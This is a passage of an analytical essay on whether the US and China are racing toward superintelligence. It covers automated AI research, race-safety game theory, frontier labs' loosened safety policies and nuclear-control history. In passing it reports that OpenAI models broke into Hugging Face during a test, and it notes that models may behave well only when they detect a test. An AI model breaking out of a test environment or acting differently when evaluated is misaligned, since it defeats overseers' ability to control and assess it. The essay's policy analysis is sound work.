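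Abiri is most persuasive on security. He expects deregulation to leave a country more exposed to cyberattacks and AI-generated disinformation in the near term, then to biological weapons, and eventually to AGI that nobody can control. A country gains nothing by being the first to expose itself to these dangers. But capabilities spread fast, as he points out, and that also limits what a national law can do. If an American rule keeps dangerous biological knowledge out of American models, and a foreign model offers the same help six months later, the rule has delayed access by only six months. His argument is therefore a better case for shared rules than for strict rules in one country.

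Zhou found more evidence in the summer of 2026. In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Zhou reports that it came fourth out of 189 models in a ranking by the analysis firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. DeepSeek followed with V4 Pro, which came close to the best closed models on a test of software engineering. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on a cybersecurity test, beating GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos 5. All three are free to download under licence, and running them costs a fraction of the price of comparable American models. Zhou concludes that the gap keeps narrowing.

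Zhou chooses tests on which Chinese models did well. More seriously, the comparison leaves out the unreleased models that worry employees at Anthropic and OpenAI. If a lead ever proved decisive, it would be in models like those, and nobody has published a measurement of that gap.

American companies offer another reason why the public gap may mislead. The Internet Governance Project reports that in the summer of 2026, executives at Anthropic and OpenAI privately warned Washington that Chinese firms were catching up by "distilling" American models. A developer distills a rival's model by sending it a very large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Both companies regard the practice as illicit. Others in the industry feared that Washington would respond by banning open-weight models, and on July 24 Huang published a letter against restrictions, supported by more than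 100 companies, including Google and Microsoft.

If the complaints are true, a follower relies on copying the leader and can stay close only as long as the leader sells access to its best models. If they are exaggerated, Chinese laboratories are capable of more on their own, and withholding American models would achieve less. In both cases, the public gap is short today.

Some sceptics also doubt that a longer lead would matter much. One argues in a piece for the Lowy Institute that if American laboratories achieve superintelligence, Chinese ones are probably well placed to follow closely. Unless the advantage is immediately decisive, the United States may lose its monopoly on superintelligence, as it did with the atomic bomb. The writer prefers to talk about winning "the AI future", since the race has no clear end and so cannot have a winner.

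### If AI does the research

That argument depends heavily on the word "immediately". The usual reply is that once AI systems do AI research themselves, a few months could be enough. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by Kokotajlo and colleagues in 2025, describes how this could happen. According to Inference Magazine's review, also titled *AI 2027*, human researchers in the scenario no longer contribute by June 2027, and by September AI does all the research, with progress 50 times faster than when the review appeared. Both governments nationalise their programmes, and the laboratories stop releasing their best models.

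If the follower goes through the same acceleration later, the gap between the leader and the follower is the length of the lead multiplied by the speed of research. The table shows that gap as the time researchers would need to close it at the normal pace.

| Speed of research | Lead of 1 month | Lead of 3 months | Lead of 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 month | 3 months | 1 year |
| 10 times faster | 10 months | 2.5 years | 10 years |
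| 50 times faster | About 4 years | 12.5 years | 50 years |

At 50 times the normal speed, a lead of five to seven months would match the 20 to 30 years in Aschenbrenner's Gulf War example. So even if Abiri is right that leads last only months, Aschenbrenner could still be right that months would be enough.

The 50-fold figure comes from a scenario, and nobody has observed anything like it. But according to Rendall and colleagues, more than half of respondents to the 2023 survey of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that technology would advance more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Amodei thinks the acceleration has already begun.

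The lead could grow because automated researchers are programs, and the United States has far more computing power to run them. But a country must still build, test and deploy a weapon after designing it, and factories would not run 50 times faster just because laboratories did. A leader with twelve extra years of software progress but the same number of missiles would have a large advantage in cyberattacks and perhaps a small one elsewhere. Fearon's doubts about disarming a nuclear power would still apply. Even so, automated research is the best reason not to dismiss short leads, and sceptics who point only to the narrow gap between public models have not answered this argument.

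### Institutions, markets and the pace of change

Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists who call AI a normal technology, focus on the delay between an invention and its effects. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they and Rishi Bommasani accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the speed of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They take automated AI research seriously without assuming that it will lead to superintelligence, and they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, the country that gains most from AI will be the one whose hospitals, companies and ministries learn to use it well, even if its best model comes out a few months after its rivals'.

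Zhou reports that only 13% of companies in the European Union use AI, though they can buy the same models as anyone else. He also describes how OpenAI suspended a large computing project in north-east England in April 2026. Industrial electricity there cost about four times as much as in the United States, and connecting to the grid could take three to eight years, a wait OpenAI could not shorten even with its capable models.

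Milton Mueller's "third narrative", his alternative to the stories of catastrophe and of a race with China, is similar but puts more trust in markets. He treats AI as one part of a global digital economy that should develop under market constraints, and he prefers evidence from sales, investment and actual uses to forecasts. In his view, American and Chinese developers both drive progress, and customers choose from both. Chips are the third most traded product in the world after oil and cars, and their supply chain runs through South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and China. The costs and benefits of AI therefore do not follow national borders closely enough for a nation to win. He thinks AI should be governed much like the internet.

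Mueller describes the commercial competition well. When Zhipu released the inexpensive GLM 5.2, businesses adopted it for its price, whatever their governments thought about China. But governments can close a borderless market, as Washington's June controls on two of Anthropic's models showed. His description of AI as ordinary digital technology also assumes away the danger that most worries his opponents, which is that models can do harm before businesses adopt them, as the models that broke into Hugging Face did.

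The argument that institutions adopt AI slowly does not apply to an AI company that uses its own models to build better ones, because the company controls the whole process. A slow hospital delays the benefits of AI in medicine, and a slow defence ministry delays its military use, but neither delays that company's work. If the main danger lies in how society uses AI, there is probably more time than either side of the race debate believes, but if it lies inside the AI companies, slow adoption elsewhere offers little protection.

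### How to recognise a real race

A country racing to superintelligence should behave differently from one competing in an ordinary industry. The table compares some of those expected differences with what governments and companies have done in public.

| Sign of a race to superintelligence | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The government names it as a goal | National plans stress applications; the five-year plan will "explore" general AI | A commission urged a crash programme; the White House talks mainly about market dominance |
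| The state runs one large project | No public sign | No public sign, but private companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Developers hide their best work | Leading companies release open-weight models | Leading companies keep many models closed and hold some back |
| The government denies its rival supplies | Limits on rare-earth exports | Limits on chip exports, loosened for the H20 and H200 |
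| Laboratories automate their research | Zhipu wants a self-training model | Claude models write most of Anthropic's code |

American companies look a lot like they are racing, but the American and Chinese governments do not quite fit that description. Rendall and colleagues do not yet see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke conclude that the race to AGI is real, but that American companies are racing one another and using the threat of China as a justification. This would be better news than a race between superpowers, because Congress can make rules for every American company at once but cannot make them for China.

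The open-weight releases are the strongest evidence from China that there is no race, since a company that gives away a model cannot keep a monopoly on it. The releases may not continue, because a company that is behind wins customers by giving its models away and has less reason to do so once it is ahead. If China's leading developers stopped publishing their models while the state gathered chips into a few guarded data centres, the case that there is no race would be much weaker. An American decision to end the chip exceptions and take over the laboratories would give Beijing similar grounds for alarm.

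Mistakes about a rival's progress have done harm before. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports that several Manhattan Project scientists came to believe that wrong assessments of German and Soviet progress had driven the rush to build the atomic bomb. It also finds evidence that Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI. Some of them called one of DeepSeek's models a "Sputnik moment", and American technology shares fell sharply. Later analysis suggested that observers could have predicted the model's performance from existing trends.

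### Whether belief can start a race

Two governments that are both mistaken about each other could still end up in a race, and it might not take much. In the starting case of the expected-value example in the case for stopping, holding back was better if a government saw at least a 26% chance that its rival would do the same. A government that starts at 40% should therefore hold back. If alarming reports persuade it that the chance is only 20%, racing becomes the better choice, even if the reports are wrong. Its rival then sees a real crash programme and lowers its own estimate.

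There is some evidence of this in politics and trade. When the Trump administration released its AI plan in July 2025, Sacks of New America was at a conference in Shanghai. A Chinese participant there pointed out that the plan's opening line about "global dominance" made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. Qing Yuan blames export controls for a loss of trust that has held up joint work on risk and on military AI. Yang writes in the essays on Qiushi's website that outside pressure often stimulates innovation and could push China to develop its own chips and software. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* calls the cycle a "snowball effect", in which tighter American controls lead a cornered China to look for leverage, possibly around Taiwan.

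A Cambridge anthology that the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) announced in June argues that whether an AI race exists matters less than the fact that believing in one can create it. Contributor Verity Harding, a former head of policy at DeepMind, calls the idea of a race "a self-fulfilling prophecy that fosters nationalism" (quoted in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*).

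Americans have warned of a Chinese AGI project since 2017. In those nine years, the warnings have intensified the contest over chips, but they have not so far led China to start a crash programme to build AGI. This counts against the view that such warnings are enough to create a race. It also counts against the usual reply from people who want to race, that China would do so whatever Americans said, because some sign of a crash programme should have appeared by now if that were true.

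That could change quickly, because for most of that period few people in Beijing seem to have believed that superintelligence was close. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks it is destabilising for one side to see a contest for permanent dominance while the other sees an ordinary industry. He asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if leaders had held vastly different ideas of what the weapons could do. If Chinese leaders come to share the American view of the stakes, they may want a race or an agreement. The first signs after the Qiushi essay pointed slightly towards agreement. Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after the essay appeared, and said the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. jacquesthibs notes that China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail.

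## Whether competition makes developers less careful

American AI companies compete fiercely, even if Washington and Beijing are not racing to superintelligence. People who want to slow the companies down usually believe that competition makes developers cut corners on safety. The careful-leader argument works only if a company can stay ahead without rushing. Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of the problem, and there is now some evidence of how companies behave under competitive pressure.

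### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presents the best-known model. In the model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, which measures how good it is at building AI, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

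Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team does not mind who wins if *e* is 0, but considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *D*. The leader's safety level follows in four steps:

1. The leader picks *s*. To overtake it, the laggard has to make up the gap by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *D*.
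2. If the laggard overtakes, its AI works with a probability of almost *s* − *D*, so overtaking is worth about *s* − *D*.
3. If the laggard lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the laggard.
4. The laggard therefore overtakes if *s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

The leader chooses *s* = *D*/*e*, the highest safety level that gives the laggard no reason to undercut it. If *D*/*e* is more than 1, the leader can choose complete safety.

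With a lead of 0.2 and *e* = 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If *e* falls to 0.4, the safety level rises to 0.5. The leader could not raise it to 0.6, because the laggard would then get more by overtaking (almost 0.4) than by losing (0.36). The table gives the chance of disaster for three leads.

| Lead (*D*) | *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 75% |
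| 0.2 | 80% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 0% |

So a longer lead leaves more room for safety, as Amodei and Aschenbrenner say, but the same lead of 0.4 can mean complete safety or a 60% chance of disaster, depending on *e*.

"Enmity", or *e*, measures how bad a rival's victory is compared with a disaster, rather than hatred. The expected-value example in the case for stopping starts with a government that values winning at 100, a rival's victory at −200 and loss of control at −1,000. For that government, a rival's victory is 300 points worse than winning and loss of control is 1,100 points worse, so its *e* is 300/1,100, or about 0.27. If it were behind by 0.2, the leader could choose a safety level of about 0.73.

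The leader's safety level depends on the laggard's enmity, not the leader's own. If the United States is ahead, its safety level depends on how bad Beijing thinks an American victory would be. American talk of "global dominance" therefore makes the race more dangerous for Americans too. Convincing Chinese officials that losing control of AI would be a catastrophe makes the race safer, even if relations do not improve.

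### More rivals and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when chance sets each team's capability somewhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. If µ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners, and the race is safer. With µ = 2 and *e* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
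| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger because the best two are likely to be closer together. The leader's average margin is a third of µ with two teams and a sixth of µ with five. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

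More surprisingly, a team that knows nothing about anyone's capability has less reason to cut corners, because it cannot tell whether doing so would change the outcome. A team that knows a rival is just behind can work out exactly how much safety to give up. This result counts against Kreps's hope that rival states would be safer if they could see each other's progress, although when both enmity and µ are low, it is safer for teams to know everybody's capability than only their own.

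But it depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the model. If one state's score is higher by *d*, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−*md*)),

where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. A score advantage of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 73% if it is 5 and 98% if it is 20. When luck matters a lot, a state gains little by cutting corners, so it takes more care.

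In their main example, when *m* was above about 6, the race was more dangerous if states knew each other's capabilities than if they knew only their own. Below that, openness made the race safer, mainly because states that found they were far apart in capability competed less. Their historical example is the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted about their missiles without offering proof, and the US Air Force privately believed it was far behind. The United States built quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles while the Soviet Union had 4.

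Nobody has measured *m*, the decisiveness of the race, for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one. Frontier companies mostly improve known methods with more compute, so their race may be fairly decisive. That would make close competition more dangerous and openness about progress less helpful.

If the model assumes that the loser's experiments can cause a disaster too, and not only the winner's, both states take less care, because each controls only part of the risk. That assumption seems closer to AI development, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test.

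### Why safety research can make a race more dangerous

In these models, each team acts once. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that repeatedly decide whether to use a technology now or wait until they understand it better. One of their results is that investing in safety can increase risk, which Hatz (2025) highlights in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*.

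Safety research can raise the chance of a disaster if it leads a company to release a more powerful model. In an invented example, a company can release a modest model with a 2% chance of causing a disaster or a powerful one with a 20% chance. It thinks 20% is too high and releases the modest model. Researchers then halve the powerful model's risk to 10%, and the company decides this is acceptable and releases it. The chance of disaster has risen from 2% to 10%. Economists call this risk compensation. It stops once the company is already releasing its most powerful model, because any further safety improvement then reduces the risk.

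Stafford and colleagues also disagree with Armstrong's model about close races. If two bitter rivals are nearly level, the one slightly behind may gamble on an unsafe AI because it has no other way to win. If it catches up, it can be more careful, so the danger falls. A laggard that is far behind, or less hostile, waits instead. This result depends on the laggard having a real chance to catch up by waiting, which Armstrong's teams do not have.

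Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, find that cheaper computing power can also make developers either safer or less safe, depending on whether safety or performance improves faster with extra compute. Subsidising the less careful developer would be hard to defend in Congress, but they find that a government that wants safety should often do so, because the careful developer will give up less safety to keep up.

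### When restraint is stable

Other models represent carefulness as a choice between racing and holding back. In the one-off RAND game from the case for stopping, Abraham and colleagues compare the expected gain from hurrying, (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), with the shared loss from haste, *c*. The gain was 16 in the earlier example, so if *c* is 10, each country has a net incentive of 6 to race.

They also study a longer game in which both countries invest in AI round after round until one of them gets AGI. Let *p* be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. In the meantime, a country earns *C* per round if both are careful and *F* if it alone hurries. Mutual care is stable if

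((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*.

If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the left side is about 0.7, so a small advantage from being careful is enough. The left side rises to 6 at a 50% chance and to 54 at 90%. Restraint is therefore easier to sustain when both countries think AGI is a long way off.

The condition is hard to meet because the developer with the best model tends to win the most customers. *F* is then larger than *C*, and developers gain by hurrying even before AGI arrives. Countries can counter this incentive by threatening to race forever if the other side ever races, but the threat only works if they can detect cheating.

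Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful in *The Manhattan Trap*, which calls the race a trust dilemma. They assume that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and care most about survival. Such a state gains little by racing alone, because winning could still bring war, loss of control or a coup by the few people in charge of the AI.

In their illustrative payoffs, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, the expected payoff is 10*q* for holding back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) for racing. Holding back is better if *q* is above one in nine, or about 11%.

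But Katzke and Futerman also describe a case that needs far more trust. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, it will go ahead. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. Adding the risk of war would lower that threshold. Both cases are trust dilemmas, so knowing that a situation is a trust dilemma is little help in predicting whether states will reach an agreement. How much trust they need depends almost entirely on how much a state gains by racing alone.

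The results of recent papers depend heavily on their assumptions. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models a single-round game between the United States and China and finds that they sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

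### A race between companies

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models companies instead of countries in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026). Three companies decide how much of their compute to devote to making their AI more capable. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A company that reaches the second level sooner is more likely to win the market, but a catastrophe at any one company destroys that prize for all three.

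Companies go too fast because they want to beat their rivals and because each counts only its own share of the danger it creates. In the main scenario, they get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%. Making every company spend a quarter of its compute on safety, without limiting its speed, would reduce the chance only to 54%.

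Gan presents these figures as illustrations, not estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's research group. Gan also assumes that racing companies spend half their compute on capability research, then calculates how strongly they must want to win to explain that choice. His finding that rivalry explains most of the excess danger therefore follows partly from this assumption. On average, rivalry explains 65% of the difference between racing and the common rule, but only 44% if he starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe.

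The benefit of delay also depends on the assumption that safety researchers learn at a steady rate, whatever models they have. If Amodei is right that they learn much more from stronger models, extra months with weaker models would help less than Gan's figures imply.

Gan also finds that companies would slow to the common pace if each published every discovery at once, because none could get ahead by hurrying. This is compatible with Armstrong's warning about information. Teams hurry when they know a rival is close, but sharing all discoveries leaves no lead to compete for. Gan acknowledges that real companies publish late and keep a lot secret. Foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

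In Gan's model, one company slowing down has much less effect than a rule that binds all of them, because its rivals slow down only partly. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed on September 29, 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so each company still gains as much as before by going faster.

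According to Gan, hidden capabilities make it harder for two companies to keep to a slow pace in a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh. Companies that can respond to each other need to know whether a rival is still holding back. In Armstrong's model, teams choose only once, so they can use information about a rival only to decide how far to cut corners.

### What companies have done

None of these models measures how much safety a real company gives up. Companies' own policies are the clearest evidence that they consider giving up any. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out what safeguards a dangerous AI model needs. In April 2025, OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and stay more protective than the other developer.

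Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has moved in the same direction. The original 2023 version committed the company to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. A 2024 version allowed Anthropic to relax the required safeguards if a rival had already gone ahead without them, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the danger. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to pause alone and separated what it would do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that making such commitments alone made little sense while competitors pressed ahead.

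This is close to the prediction of Armstrong's model that a developer lowers its safety level when a rival does. The shared cost in the RAND model rests on the same assumption as Anthropic's reason in 2024, that a second hasty developer adds no danger. That may be true of a particular misuse, such as getting help with a weapon that another company's model already provides. It's much less convincing for loss of control, because either of two poorly controlled systems could cause a disaster.

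A clause that permits weaker safeguards is also weaker evidence than an actual cut to them. The best-documented cuts are in testing time. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed safety tests for its GPT-4o model into a single week to meet a launch date. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that, because of competitive pressure, testers had only days to examine OpenAI's newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Faster testing is not always worse, but some dangers take time to find, and testers found some of GPT-4's only after months.

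The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" described the same "intense competitive pressure". Investors add to that pressure because about 40% of the American stock market is tied to the AI boom, according to Axios.

However, competition does not determine every decision developers make. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, it had not released the model. OpenAI's pause in training after the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's six-week delay were small, but a company that always put speed first would have done neither. We can't tell how much more careful these companies would have been without rivals, because there is no frontier company without rivals to compare them with.

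### What experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 risks from AI. The survey ran for three rounds in late 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous ratings, read each other's reasons and can then revise their ratings.

The experts rated the severity of "competitive dynamics" at 3.49 out of 5, the same as dangerous capabilities and the category of weapons and cyberattacks, and slightly above every other risk. If governments and companies carried on as they were, the experts estimated a 16.6% chance that competition would lead to catastrophe by 2030. With practical, cost-effective precautions, they thought the chance would fall to 7%, one of the largest reductions for any risk. For dangerous capabilities, it would fall from 21.5% to 12%. The experts seem to consider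 competition unusually responsive to policy, although Saeri and colleagues point out that the higher risks had more room to fall.

In this study, more than a million deaths or losses of more than $100 billion would count as a "catastrophe", a threshold far below human extinction. The study's definition of competitive dynamics already said that a race increases the risk of unsafe releases, so the ratings can't be used to test whether competition makes developers careless. They are evidence of how seriously experts take that danger, and the comments help to explain why. Experts named race pressures and first-mover advantages among the causes of the most severe risks. But when all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common answers.

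The experts in the study thought that users and the public were the most vulnerable to AI risks, while developers and governments were the most responsible for dealing with them. The teams in Armstrong's race model suffer from the disasters they cause, so a company that can pass much of the harm on to other people has less reason to be careful than any of those teams.

### Safety work that makes better products

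Some safety work also makes AI more useful, so models of competition that assume safety work slows developers down can overstate the problem. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on people's judgements of good and bad answers, a technique that grew out of alignment research. People preferred answers from one of these models, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The trained models were also more truthful. The same technique later helped make ChatGPT a success, so a company that had skipped this safety work would have fallen behind.

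*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) gives more examples. Self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from data that nobody has labelled, can make the model more accurate and easier to monitor. An agent with a better understanding of the world is more capable and less likely to cause harm by accident. But the paper warns that if researchers improve a safety score mainly by making the model more capable, they may bring the dangers closer. It therefore recommends that they report the effect on capabilities alongside the effect on safety.

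The overlap is also limited to certain kinds of work. Customers notice when a model ignores instructions or makes things up, and a company that guards its models against theft protects its lead. But customers see an extra month of testing only as a delay, and they can't easily tell whether a model behaves well just because it has detected a test. A company in a race has good commercial reasons to make its models reliable, but much weaker ones to keep looking for a rare danger that would mostly hurt other people.

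## How scientists and governments divided over nuclear weapons

The closest precedent for the dispute over AI is the dispute over nuclear weapons, which began in 1944, before anyone had tested a bomb. Some scientists who built the first atomic bombs wanted to put the technology under international control before other countries had it. Most officials in charge wanted to keep the American lead, or at least to give it up last. The officials won almost every argument until the 1960s, when each superpower could destroy the other and both had reasons to accept some limits.

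### The Franck Report and the Szilard petition

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August. He urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and to start talks on controlling atomic energy. That September, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, made a similar case in a memo described in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history of these early proposals. They thought other countries could catch up within four years and that too much secrecy could lead to an arms race. Churchill and Roosevelt still kept the project secret from Stalin, whose spies already knew a good deal about it.

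The scientists had worked fast because they feared a German bomb. After Germany surrendered in May 1945, some of them at the project's Chicago laboratory began to ask what the bomb was now for. Seven of them, including Leo Szilard, formed a committee under the physicist James Franck. On June 11, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) warned the government that secrecy would protect the United States for only a few years, since physicists elsewhere knew the basic facts. Buying up uranium would not protect it either, because a country as large as the Soviet Union was bound to have some. Even a bigger arsenal would not make the country safe, since a rival who feared being outgunned might be tempted to strike first. The only protection the committee saw was an international agreement or the dispersal of American industry and city populations across the country.

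They therefore cared a great deal about how the world would first learn of the bomb, and they advised against a surprise attack on Japan whether or not Moscow could be trusted. If an agreement was possible, a surprise attack would destroy the trust it needed, so they proposed a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island, with the United Nations watching. If no agreement was possible, they still thought an early attack was a mistake, because it would start the race at once. By waiting, the United States could build a large stockpile while other countries were still guessing whether a bomb would work.

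They expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the test surprised most American intelligence and military planners.

But the government's Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on the bomb, had already concluded on May 31 that the United States should try to keep its nuclear superiority in case relations with other countries worsened, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The Nuclear Museum notes that almost all its members were civilians. The committee also had a panel of four leading physicists, Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, who disagreed with Franck.

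In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), dated June 16, the panel told the committee that it could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". It said that the project's scientists who favoured a demonstration wanted to outlaw the bomb, while those who favoured using it cared more about preventing war in general and thought its use would improve the chances of peace. The panel also recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb beforehand and asking for their ideas on cooperation. The committee sided with the panel on June 21, according to the Department of Energy, but reduced the advice about the Soviet Union to a suggestion that Truman mention a new weapon to Stalin at Potsdam.

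Szilard tried once more on July 17, when he and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945). They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. They also argued that the American lead brought an "obligation of restraint", because a country that set the precedent of using the bomb would find it harder to bring such weapons under control. Neither Truman nor Stimson, the Secretary of War, saw the petition before Hiroshima, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Szilard Petition*. Officials later drew up lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often gave the date they left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition from the archives, reasonably suspects that somebody used the lists to punish the signers.

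The scientists who wanted restraint had several disadvantages. Americans were still dying in the war, and delay seemed likely to mean more deaths. Their most famous colleagues advised against restraint. Because the project was secret, they could appeal only to officials who had already decided. AI employees, by contrast, could make their case publicly in "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, and two of their employers endorsed it.

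### The fight over civilian control

Once the bomb was public knowledge, the scientists could campaign openly, and they won their next fight. In October 1945 Truman backed the May-Johnson bill, which the Interim Committee had helped to draft. The bill would have created a powerful commission and sometimes allowed military officers to fill its top posts. Anyone who shared atomic information could have faced a fine of up to $100,000 or five years in prison. Bush and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, testified for the bill. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence found it acceptable.

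Many scientists in Chicago and at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge did not support the bill. When the House committee allowed only one day of hearings, they went to Washington, formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists and gained allies in a trade union federation, the League of Women Voters and the Farm Bureau. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes how public support won them a second day of hearings and helped change Truman's mind. He had withdrawn his support for the bill by the end of November, according to the American Physical Society.

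Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement bill in December 1945, and Truman signed it on August 1, 1946. The act put a civilian Atomic Energy Commission in charge of both bombs and peaceful uses, but it did not limit how many bombs could be built. A spy case in February had alarmed Congress, and The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that late changes brought back heavy punishments for spreading nuclear secrets. The scientists had wanted openness because they thought secrecy would make other countries suspicious. With these changes, they lost the part of the bill that mattered most for international control.

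### From Acheson-Lilienthal to the Baruch Plan

International control was a serious proposal in 1946. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, was a hawk at first, but he came to favor cooperation when he found that having the bomb did not make the Soviets easier to bargain with. In January he set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee asked a group of consultants to draft a plan. David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, chaired the group, and Oppenheimer was its leading physicist.

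The consultants decided that inspection alone would fail, because a country with its own enrichment plants could use them to make bombs. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations that would own every uranium mine and do all the dangerous work itself, while countries could run only safer activities under licence. The authority would also do weapons research, because the consultants thought it needed to be at the front of the field to recognise a threat.

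To guard against cheating, the authority would spread its plants among several countries. If one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would still have their own and some time to respond. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, enforcement depended on openness and cooperation instead of immediate punishment. The consultants also believed that the authority could "denature" fuel so that nobody could make a bomb from it, but Zaidi and Dafoe point out that this is impossible.

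Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. Baruch did not want to be a messenger for other people's ideas, and he changed the terms in ways that made them much harder for Moscow to accept. In June 1946, in *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), he told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose between "World Peace or World Destruction". Five days later, Andrei Gromyko answered with a Soviet plan.

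| Question | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would control the material? | UN authority owns all mines and dangerous plants | UN authority runs dangerous plants; private firms mine and refine | Each country, with UN committees watching |
| What would happen first? | Set up the authority, then transfer material in phases | Survey Soviet resources | Destroy all bombs within three months |
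| When would the US give up its bombs? | In phases, once the authority exists | At the end of several stages | Almost at once |
| What about violators? | Warning time and a balance of plants | Swift and certain punishment, possibly atomic attack | Penalties under each country's own law |
| Could a great power veto action? | Left open | No | Yes |

Baruch's order of steps favoured the United States. The Soviet Union would reveal its resources at the start, while the United States would give up little until later and could withdraw before then. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. Gromyko's order favoured the Soviet Union, since the United States would destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some.

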